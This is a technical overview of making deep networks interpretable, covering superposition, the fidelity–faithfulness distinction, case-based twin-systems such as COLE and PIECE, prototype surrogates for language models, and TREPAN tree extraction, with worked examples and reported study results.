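# Making Deep Networks Less Opaque: Transparent Design and Transparent Surrogates

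## Why deep networks are opaque, and what a faithful explanation is

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, for instance the pixels of a photograph into a probability that the photograph shows a dog. Instead of a programmer writing its rules by hand, a training procedure runs through many examples and adjusts the program's internal numbers until the outputs come close to the right answers. Deep networks, which work in many stages, power today's image classifiers and language models, and they predict well. But a loan officer or a doctor who gets an answer from one usually cannot find out why it produced that answer. Engineers call a model a black box when people can see its outputs but not the reasons for them, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries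 to supply those reasons.

### What a network computes

The stages are called layers. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes the traditional network as having three: an input layer with the features of the case, a hidden layer, and an output layer. Deep networks have many hidden layers. Each layer consists of nodes, or neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which is passed to the next layer. Weights and biases stay fixed once training ends, while activations vary with the input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a network, in simplified form, as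 a sequence of linear and non-linear maps.

Anyone who has the file can print every weight and redo the arithmetic behind any answer, so nothing is literally hidden. But the arithmetic does not amount to a reason, partly because of the non-linear step. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. On inputs 2 and 3, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0, and raising the first input to 2.9 changes nothing. On inputs 4 and 3, the activation is 1, and any rise in the first input raises it by the same amount. The weight is the same in both cases, but its effect depends on the other input, and large networks stack enormous numbers of these neurons.

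This might still be manageable if each neuron stood for something recognisable. Some do, especially in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), this seems to be rare in large language models. Many neurons there are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", represented by a direction in the space of activations. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

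*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is on (1) or off (0), and the layer stores the first minus the second. Applying a ReLU to the stored number reads back the first feature, and applying it to the number's negative reads back the second. If only the first feature is on, the stored number is 1 and the readings are correct, at 1 and 0. If only the second is on, the readings are 0 and 1, also correct. When both are on, they cancel and both read as off. For independent features that are each on 5% of the time, this error happens once in 400 inputs. A purely linear readout does much worse, never recovering more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

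Networks learn arrangements like this on their own during training. Elhage's group trained a small network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two opposing pairs. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. Fitting in more features than there are dimensions causes interference, so a readout for one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours, and anyone who inspects a single neuron sees a mixture of features.

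It is less certain how far this applies to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know. Shi and colleagues add that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, when the feature directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. Researchers do not start with a list of a real network's features, so they must estimate both the features and their directions.

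### Transparent design and transparent surrogates

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the programme that gave explainable AI much of its vocabulary. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), it drew up the plan in 2015, began the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021. The plan had three strategies, which *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, defines as follows.

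- **Deep explanation** modifies deep learning so that the network learns features that are easier to explain, or adds a component that generates explanations.
- **Interpretable models** are techniques that learn something more structured or causal from the start, such as a list of rules.
- **Model induction** treats any existing model as a black box, experiments with its inputs and outputs, and infers an approximate model that people can read.

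Interpretable models are a form of transparent design, since they are built so that people can read specified parts of their computation. Model induction produces a transparent surrogate, a second model that explains the first without changing it. Deep explanation doesn't fit fully into either category. Changing what the network learns is design, but one team in the programme wanted to train a second deep network to explain the first, and that network would also be hard to interpret.

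David Gunning, who managed the programme, described the surrogate idea in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* as training a decision tree alongside a complex network and using the tree to explain the network. He conceded that the induced model may not be the exact algorithm in the black box. Keane and Kenny call one version of this pairing a twin-system, in which the network makes the predictions and a separate, readable system that works from the same data explains them.

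One reason to approximate a deep network, rather than build a readable model in the first place, is that the readable model may be less accurate. Gunning and Aha saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning the most accurate and least explainable method. They illustrated it with a graph they called notional, so the graph shows a hypothesis rather than measurements. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. But even when a model is designed to be transparent, the claim that it is "inherently interpretable" needs checking, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to words. Many researchers took those weights for a built-in explanation until later experiments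 cast doubt on that interpretation.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it explains. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. These terms are not used consistently. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), for example, treat "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as two names for one property in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* An invented loan example shows why it is useful to distinguish them.

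A bank has 100 past applications, 60 from people with a high income in postcode A and 40 from people with a low income in postcode B. Income and postcode therefore always coincide. The bank's network uses only postcode. An analyst who cannot look inside the network fits a one-line surrogate to its outputs and gets "approve if income is high".

| Income | Postcode | Past cases | Network (uses postcode) | Surrogate (uses income) |
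|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | 60 | Approve | Approve |
| Low | B | 40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | B | 0 | Refuse | Approve |
| Low | A | 0 | Approve | Refuse |

The two models agree on all 100 cases, so fidelity is perfect, but the explanation is wrong. A refused applicant who believes it, finds a better-paid job and applies again from the same address will be refused again. The error can't be found by examining the 100 cases, but it shows up when one feature is changed and the other is held fixed, as in either of the last two rows.

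Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved the point in general form with two features that are always equal, a black box that uses one and an explanation that uses the other. To test how such explanations affect people's trust, they built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and fitted explanations to it. One explanation matched the model's outputs on 98.2% of test cases but left out race and gender and used features that law students had said they wanted to see, such as earlier failures to appear in court. Of the law students who saw the actual model, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the explanation. Only 41 students took part, spread over four conditions, so each percentage rests on roughly ten people, but the gap is large. The explanation had high fidelity and high plausibility, but it hid the model's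 use of race and gender, which the students most needed to know about.

Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The loan example is a counterexample to this assumption. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so some input will always show a gap between the two. Rather than demand perfect faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and over which range of inputs.

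### How to test an explanation

The easiest test is to run the surrogate and the network on the same inputs and count how often their outputs match, or average the squared gap between them. This needs no access to the network's interior, but the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. In the loan example, agreement is 100% on past cases and 50% if the four rows of the table count equally. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the effect on a small network that sorts points into two classes. Burger fitted a simple surrogate to the network's outputs around each of 50 points where the network gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities. The mean squared gap between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 close to the point, the area such a surrogate is meant to describe.

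A surrogate that agrees with the network can also be wrong about the world. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The German research centre DFKI describes a partial remedy, which is to compare the two models' attributions (scores for how much each input feature contributed) as well as their outputs, and see whether the top features overlap. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) supports this extra check, finding that matching predictions do not imply matching attributions.

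Interventions test faithfulness more directly. The experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) did this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with loans from LendingClub. They trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. One version breaks the correlations between features and gives credit only to features the model uses. The other preserves those correlations, so it can also give credit to features the model doesn't use. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the ranking that breaks correlations.

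A drawback of that ranking is that breaking correlations can give the model impossible cases. When Burger added random noise to US census records, about 73% of the generated records broke physical limits, for example with a negative capital gain. A network will return an output for such a record, but it is not obvious that the output matters. High earners in postcode B are a fairer test, because such people could actually apply to the bank.

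Experimenters can also intervene on activations inside a network, and it matters exactly what they claim to have found. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, from a feature being present in the activations to an account that predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Substitution falls between these, and involves replacing the activations with a reconstruction and finding that the network still behaves the same way. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, like the loan surrogate, the reconstruction can preserve the outputs without reproducing the computation.

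Experimenters can sometimes set up a test so that they know the right answer beforehand. Lakkaraju and Bastani's "black box" was itself a readable set of rules, so they knew it used race and gender. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and counted how many each ranking recovered. The version that respects correlations recovered more of them, although it had been the worse guide to the loan model. Knowing which features generated the data therefore does not necessarily reveal which ones the network uses. Baer and colleagues similarly point out that high accuracy on a synthetic test does not prove that a network relies on the features its testers planted. Success on a case simple enough to have a known answer also may not carry over to a large model.

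Explanations can also be evaluated in studies with people. Gunning and Aha held that an explanation's effectiveness has to be measured on its users, through their satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance and whether they trust the system when they should. Such studies can measure plausibility and what Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls utility, meaning whether the explanation helps users reach their goals, but they don't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with it because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every highlight would be unfaithful to the model.

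A correct explanation also doesn't guarantee understanding. User studies have given inconsistent results on trust, understanding and task performance, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). Baer's group varied how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted by a hidden peak or valley, with a highlight that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region that mattered. Participants then predicted the AI's label, which they could get right half the time by guessing. They scored 69% with full coverage, 62.5% with 85% coverage (too small a difference to be conclusive), and 54% and 53% with 70% and 55% coverage. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI had used, only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlights named the right one.

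## A neural network paired with a case-based twin

The surrogate in the loan example was a one-line rule, but a surrogate can also be a file of past cases and a way to search it. Estate agents use past cases this way when they justify an asking price by pointing to a similar house that sold last year. In a twin-system, the network predicts the price and a second program looks for a past sale that makes the prediction understandable.

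### Retrieving a past case

The second program uses case-based reasoning, an AI technique that solves a new problem by reusing the answers to old ones. In its full form, the technique retrieves similar cases, reuses their answers, revises those answers where they don't fit, and retains the result as a new case. Retrieval usually uses *k*-nearest neighbours, or *k*-NN, which measures the distance between the new case (the query) and every stored case and returns the *k* closest. If the program has to make its own prediction, it takes the most common label among them. Supporters call the method naturally transparent because human experts also reason from precedent, but Keane and Kenny remark that supporters have not always tested this claim on users.

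Keane and Kenny set five conditions for a twin-system:

- It combines two techniques, a neural network and case-based reasoning, because its builders need both accuracy and interpretability.
- The two run as separate modules, side by side.
- Both work from the same dataset.
- The builders extract some description of what the network has learned, usually a set of feature weights, and use it in the retrieval step.
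- The network supplies the predictions, and the case-based module explains them.

Most systems that combine the two techniques fail at least one condition. In many, the network only computes weights, and the case-based module makes the prediction. In some systems that forecast sea temperature and oil spills, both modules are used for prediction, without either explaining the result. The fourth condition matters most for faithfulness, because without it the case-based module just makes a separate prediction from the same data.

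An example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. A network prices houses from their floor area and distance from the city centre. It values a house of 100 m², 2 km from the centre, at €400,000, and the seller asks why. Two past sales are on file. To make the features comparable, the program measures floor area in units of 100 m² and distance in units of 10 km. For each sale, it then multiplies the difference in each feature by that feature's weight and adds the results.

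| Past sale | Floor area | From centre | Price | Area gap | Location gap | Total, equal weights (1 and 1) | Total, network's weights (0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 m² | 5 km | €260,000 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| B | 140 m² | 2 km | €410,000 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

With equal weights, the program retrieves sale A, a €260,000 house, which gives the seller no reason to accept a valuation of €400,000. If the network's prices depend four times as much on location as on floor area, weights that reflect this lead the program to retrieve sale B, which supports the valuation. One way to get such weights is to measure each feature's sensitivity, the average change in the network's predictions when that feature is set to zero in every training case. If the weights misdescribe the network, the program will still retrieve a sale, and it may look convincing.

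Researchers first combined neural networks with case-based reasoning in 1989, but Keane and Kenny date the first true twins to 1999. That year, a group at KAIST, a South Korean university, began pairing networks with case files, first to predict semiconductor yields. The group compared four kinds of weights and found that sensitivity was one of the two best. At about the same time, a team in Los Angeles proposed a different measure of similarity. Its network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and the team compared patients by hidden-layer activations instead of recorded features.

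The Korean twins used global weights, which stay the same for every query. A non-linear network has no such weights, since the effect of one input can depend on the others, as in the ReLU example. So in the mid-2000s Conor Nugent and Pádraig Cunningham, in Ireland, computed new weights for each query by fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour near that query. Their group also ran some of the few user tests in the field. In early 2019 Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 papers and found 34 that described true twins, covering 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined included an adequate test of whether the cases helped anyone.

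### Searching by contribution

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE), a method that compares cases by how much each feature contributed to the output. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions plus a constant add up to the output. Comparing two cases by a feature's contributions is therefore the same as multiplying the difference between their values by the feature's weight, so searching by contributions is equivalent to a weighted search. A deep network has no fixed weight for each feature, but several attribution methods estimate the contributions directly. COLE uses these estimates in four steps.

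1. Run every training case through the network and note the class it predicts.
2. Divide the score for that class among the features, so that each training case becomes a list of contributions. The version that did best uses DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with a reference value (here zero) and passes the differences back through the layers.
3. Do the same for the query.
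4. Find the training cases whose lists are closest to the query's, and show the user the original cases.

For image networks, Kenny and Keane computed contributions for the activations in a late layer, where the network has condensed the picture into 128 or 1,000 values, rather than for pixels. The twin therefore covers only the last few layers, and the much longer computation from pixels to those activations stays opaque. The method takes little compute. On a laptop, calculating the contributions took about 40 seconds for 67,557 positions from the board game Connect-4 and just under two hours for 60,000 images. Once the contributions are stored, finding the neighbours of a new query takes a fraction of a second.

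Kenny and Keane compared methods by using the twin to make predictions too and counting how often these matched the network's predictions on test cases. They ran this comparison on seven tables of data, using networks with one hidden layer, and on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (MNIST-Fashion) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The baseline was the same search without weights, using raw features for the tables and late-layer activations for the images.

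| Data | Classes | Unweighted search | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | Several | 0.812 | 1.000 |
| Nursery | Several | 0.790 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid disease | Several | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Breast cancer | Two | 0.895 | 0.983 |
| Bank marketing | Two | 0.936 | 0.967 |
| Credit default | Two | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| Adult census | Two | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| **Mean, tables** | | **0.911** | **0.990** |
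| MNIST | Ten | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| MNIST-Fashion | Ten | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, 128 activations | Ten | 0.811 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 activations | Ten | 0.783 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, features from a 572-layer network | Ten | 0.705 | 0.984 |
| **Mean, images** | | **0.849** | **0.996** |

On the tabular datasets, the older methods fell in between, with means of 0.944 for sensitivity and 0.933 for Nugent and Cunningham's local model. Two of those datasets, Connect-4 and Nursery, account for almost three quarters of COLE's total gain over the unweighted search.

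### How much of the agreement is built in

Kenny and Keane designed the test to bring out differences between the methods. They picked datasets on which an unweighted search was relatively inaccurate, and split the tables into training and test cases in a way that challenged it. This is reasonable for ranking methods, but the gaps are probably wider than they would be on ordinary data, so the difference between 0.990 and 0.911 is a poor guide to the benefit elsewhere.

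A more serious problem comes from two other choices, which matter most in combination. Before each test, Kenny and Keane removed every training case that the network had misclassified. A twin predicts with the recorded labels of the cases it retrieves, so a case labelled "6" that the network classifies as "0" would make the twin disagree with the network even if it were the perfect neighbour. After the removal, every stored label matches the network's prediction for that case. They report in a footnote that overall agreement was worse with these cases left in, though the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

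The other choice is that COLE computes contributions to whichever class the network predicted. The query's contributions therefore already depend on the answer the twin will be scored on. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) state in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that the search finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the query. If every neighbour is in the query's predicted class, and every stored label equals the network's prediction, the twin has to agree with the network.

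For example, a twin could ignore the features and pick at random any stored case with the label the network predicted. It would score 1.000 on this test, but its explanations would be worthless.

COLE doesn't filter by class like that, but near a decision boundary it can have nearly the same effect. In the invented example below, a network's last layer has two activations. The score for "cat" is twice the first plus the second, and the score for "dog" is the first plus twice the second.

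| Case | Activations | Cat score | Dog score | Prediction | Contributions to the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1.01 and 1.00 | 3.02 | 3.01 | Cat | 2.02 and 1.00 |
| Past case 1 | 1.00 and 1.01 | 3.01 | 3.02 | Dog | 1.00 and 2.02 |
| Past case 2 | 1.50 and 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 | Cat | 3.00 and 1.00 |

The network's activations for the query and past case 1 differ by only 0.02 in total, compared with 0.49 for past case 2. But that small difference changes the prediction from cat to dog, so the contributions for past case 1 use the other set of weights and end up 2.04 away from the query's. Past case 2 is only 0.98 away, so COLE retrieves it. The choice is defensible, since a picture that the network classifies as a dog would be an odd way to explain "cat". But the user sees a clear cat and doesn't learn that the decision was nearly a tie.

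Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove a related result for attribution methods in general. Scores computed for a chosen class can leak that class, so that the highlighted features make it look more likely than it is. In their example, a patient's notes put the chance of hospital readmission at 55%, but an explanation that drops "denies" from "denies chest pain" could make it look like 80%. Their proof concerns highlighted features rather than retrieved cases, but COLE bases its search on such scores.

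Kenny and Keane's own results allow a rough check. Their two-class networks had a single output, so COLE computed contributions to the same output whatever the network predicted, and the choice of class couldn't inflate agreement. On those four datasets, mean agreement rises from 0.947 to 0.983, a real but modest gain. (Even this may overstate the gain a little, because the contributions still roughly add up to the network's output.) On the three tabular datasets with more than two classes, the mean rises from 0.863 to 1.000. Kenny and Keane noticed the difference and suggested that the extra weights in a multi-class output layer help to separate the classes. Leakage of the predicted class would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the agreement scores which explanation is right.

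So the scores support the claim that COLE finds cases the network classifies alike, but they are weaker evidence that it selects them on the same basis the network uses to classify them. *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, credits twin-systems with the highest fidelity among state-of-the-art methods. Even if that is right, fidelity measures only whether outputs match. In 2019, Kenny and Keane more cautiously placed the approach "much closer to justification than transparency". A justification gives evidence for an answer, whereas transparency would describe how the system reached it.

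In their best-known example, a network reads a handwritten "6" as "0", and the twin retrieves three training images that look like sixes but are labelled "0". Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, conclude that the network's answer was reasonable given its training. That is plausible and would be useful to anyone cleaning up the data, but it implies that images like these caused the error, which retrieval doesn't test. The direct test would be to delete the misleading zeros, retrain the network and see whether it now reads the query as "6".

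### Do the cases help people?

Volunteers were also shown the same "6" and "0". In a first study, Kenny, Keane and Molly Quinn showed people 30 digits with the network's answers, 24 of them right and 6 wrong. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) followed it with two experiments on 349 people. Half the conditions included the three training images that the twin had retrieved, and the other half showed three unrelated digits. Participants rated how far they agreed that each answer was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The wrong answers were real mistakes, which the researchers collected over several training runs because the network was right about 99% of the time.

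The explanations made wrong answers seem more correct. The average rating for a wrong answer rose from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. Ratings of right answers did not change reliably. Both increases were small and near the bottom of the scale, so people still recognised the mistakes. Ford and colleagues suggest that the retrieved images showed participants that the network was working consistently from badly labelled data. If so, participants learned something true about the error, although they were asked only whether the answer was correct.

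The researchers also varied how many mistakes people saw, and this had a larger effect. In the first experiment, wrong answers got an average rating of 1.23 when they made up 3% of the items and 1.99 when they made up 60%. Trust dropped sharply between 3% and 30% errors and then levelled off, and the explanations did not restore it. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern from three studies with error rates of 3% to 60%. These are probably the first experiment and the two that followed it, so the journal paper should not count as a separate confirmation.

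Almost everyone can read digits, so these participants could spot a mistake without help. Doctors and loan officers often can't spot mistakes on their own, which is when they would most need an explanation. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, therefore repeated the task with numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India. Their 96 English-speaking participants saw 21 familiar and 21 Kannada numerals, each with three retrieved examples. Nine of the network's answers in each set were wrong. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every numeral in it.

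| | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people identified as right | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that people identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average correctness rating of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average helpfulness rating of explanations for wrong answers (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed most of the Kannada mistakes, yet they rated the accompanying explanations as fairly helpful. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help non-experts catch errors and may have misled them. The low detection rate fits that conclusion, but every participant saw explanations, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. It does show that perceived helpfulness is a bad measure of actual help. The examples may have failed because readers can't see that a retrieved numeral belongs to a different class from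 the query unless they know how much one numeral can vary before it becomes another.

In tabular data, a past case with 30 features is hard to compare with another case, so Keane and Kenny suggest showing only the five features that matter most to the prediction. The twin would then depend on its weights both to choose the case and to choose which of its features the user sees.

### Cases that would change the answer

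All the explanations so far are factual, meaning they point to a similar case with the same outcome. In 2021, Keane and colleagues widened the definition of a twin to allow two other kinds of explanation. They illustrate these with a farmer who learns that next week's grass yield will be 23 tons. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the prediction, for example that twice the fertiliser would raise the yield to 28 tons. A semi-factual explanation describes a change that would leave the prediction the same, for example that the yield would still be 23 tons even with twice the fertiliser. Knowing this might keep the farmer from polluting a river with fertiliser that wouldn't increase the yield.

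For tables, one of their methods looks for pairs of past cases that differ in at most two features but have different outcomes, and applies the same difference to the query. Images are harder, because no stored picture is likely to differ from the query in just the right way. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) introduced PIECE, which generates the picture. The method draws on a finding from psychology that people tend to imagine a different outcome by undoing whatever was exceptional. For example, when people hear that a man died in a crash on an unusual route home, they tend to say that he might have lived if he had taken his normal route.

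PIECE does this to a network's activations. When the network misclassifies an "8" as a "3", PIECE first calculates how often each late-layer neuron is active, and what values it takes, across the training images that the network classifies as "8". It then finds the activations in the misclassified image that would be exceptional for an "8", with a probability below 5%. It replaces each of these with its expected value, starting with the least probable, if the change moves the network towards "8". A second network, trained to generate realistic digits, then draws an image whose activations match the altered ones as closely as possible. The result is the original digit with its strokes redrawn so that the network classifies it as "8".

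Stopping just before the prediction changes gives a semi-factual. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, the loop of a "9" opens until the digit resembles a "4", but the network still classifies it as a "9". *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024) traces the use of a counterfactual to guide the search for a semi-factual back to work by Cummins and Bridge in 2006.

These explanations have an advantage over retrieved neighbours because anyone with access to the network can check them by running the new image through it and seeing whether the prediction changes. Each check is a small intervention of the kind that tests faithfulness, but it confirms only that this change to the image is enough, and other changes may be enough too. For the same misread "8", Kenny and Keane show a competing method's counterfactual that also corrects the prediction, with alterations too slight for a person to see. Although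 the network responds to both, they prefer PIECE's version because it is plausible, which they measure by how close an image lies to the training data.

PIECE also fits the idea of a twin only loosely. Keane and colleagues acknowledge that it uses the case file as a source of statistics rather than retrieving a case from it. The picture comes from an image generator, which is itself a deep network. An earlier version instead returned the training image closest to the altered activations.

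### Example sentences for a language model

Retrieving whole cases works better for digits than for long texts, because two hotel reviews may share only one complaint. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) compare sentences instead. Their system, ProtoSurE, explains how a large language model sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Like a twin, it pairs an opaque module with a readable one, but the readable one is a classifier trained to imitate the language model. Training the classifier requires only sample texts and the language model's answers to them, and 128 samples can be nearly enough.

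ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares these with a set of learned prototypes, an idea taken from image classifiers. It shows the user each prototype as the training sentence closest to it. In Wei and colleagues' example, the sentence "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for "positive", so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. A reader can add these up to check the positive total of 2.02, which compares with 0.45 for "negative".

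The arithmetic fully explains ProtoSurE's own decision, but whether it also explains the language model's decision depends on how well ProtoSurE imitates the model. Across four open language models and four datasets, the two gave the same answer 89.6% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 98.6% for one model on hotel reviews down to 70.2% for a smaller model sorting encyclopedia entries by topic. In that last case, about three in ten explanations are for an answer the language model didn't give.

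These figures are lower than COLE's but are probably better evidence, because ProtoSurE has to reach its own prediction from the text. It also uses the language model's attribution scores for individual words, which could leak the answer in the way Jethani and colleagues describe. But when Wei and colleagues ran the system without the scores, agreement fell by less than one percentage point.

They also tested faithfulness by removing the sentences that an explanation ranked highest and measuring how far the language model's confidence in its answer dropped. A larger drop means the explanation had picked out sentences the model relied on. Over three language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE's drops average 0.175, against 0.138 for the best of four standard attribution methods. (The paper's table gives ProtoSurE's average as 0.192, which doesn't match its rows.) ProtoSurE also produced the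 largest drop on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, but it was only 0.005. The next largest, 0.004, came from GPT-4o-mini's own explanation of which sentences had mattered.

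## Decision trees and linear models fitted to a whole network

The explanations in the last section each concern one answer. An auditor who wants to know how a bank's network treats applicants in general needs a global surrogate, a single readable model that imitates the network across all its inputs. To make one, an analyst runs a set of examples through the network, replaces their true labels with the network's answers, and trains a decision tree or a linear model on the result. In general form, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the analyst looks for the readable model *g* that minimises

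L(*g*, *h*) + *c* · R(*g*)

Here *h* is the network, L measures how much the outputs of *g* and *h* differ, R measures how complex *g* is, and *c* sets how much fidelity the analyst will give up for simplicity. The true labels don't appear in the formula. Researchers usually evaluate the surrogate by its fidelity too. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 34 studies from 1995 to 2024 that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's.

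### Growing a tree by querying the network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, the best-known early method. Ordinary decision-tree programs run short of data as the tree grows. If a program splits 303 patients evenly four times, each branch has about 19 left, too few to choose the next question well. TREPAN avoids this shortage by making up new examples and using the trained network to label them.

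1. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network, takes its answers as the labels, and starts with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. It picks the leaf where a split could raise fidelity most. The score is the share of examples that reach the leaf times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf that 40% of examples reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A leaf that only 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05 and goes first.
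3. It makes up examples for that leaf until it has at least 1,000. Each must satisfy every condition on the path down to the leaf. Within those limits, TREPAN draws each feature's value at random, following how often the values occur in the training data, and the network supplies the label.
4. It finds the single question that best separates the classes, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be an "*m*-of-*n*" test, such as "at least two of these three are true: high income, no missed payments, ten years in the same job".
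5. A new branch stays a leaf if further queries show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of its examples get the same answer. Otherwise it joins the queue for splitting. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the tree stopped growing at 15 questions.

The third step would have prevented the mistake in the loan example. TREPAN draws income and postcode separately, so about 48% of its made-up applicants would be high earners in postcode B or low earners in postcode A, combinations that don't occur in the bank's records. The network's answers for these applicants follow postcode, so the tree would split on postcode. But drawing features separately also produces impossible cases, as with Burger's census records, and a tree with only 15 questions may use some on people who can't exist.

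Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, using networks with at most 40 hidden neurons. For comparison, they trained C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the reading of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
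| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They recovered 80% of the network's accuracy advantage over C4.5 on heart disease but only 29% on protein-coding DNA. They also had fewer questions, but an *m*-of-*n* question takes longer to read. The promoter tree had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2). Craven and Shavlik used such counts to argue that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they did not test this on readers.

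The fidelity figures look high partly because two models that are usually right will usually agree. On promoters, a two-class task, the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%. If their errors were unrelated, they would still agree on 80.5% of cases, so the tree's fidelity of 85.7% is only a little higher than two separately trained models might reach. The voting tree's fidelity of 95.9% is stronger evidence, since unrelated errors would produce about 84% agreement on that task.

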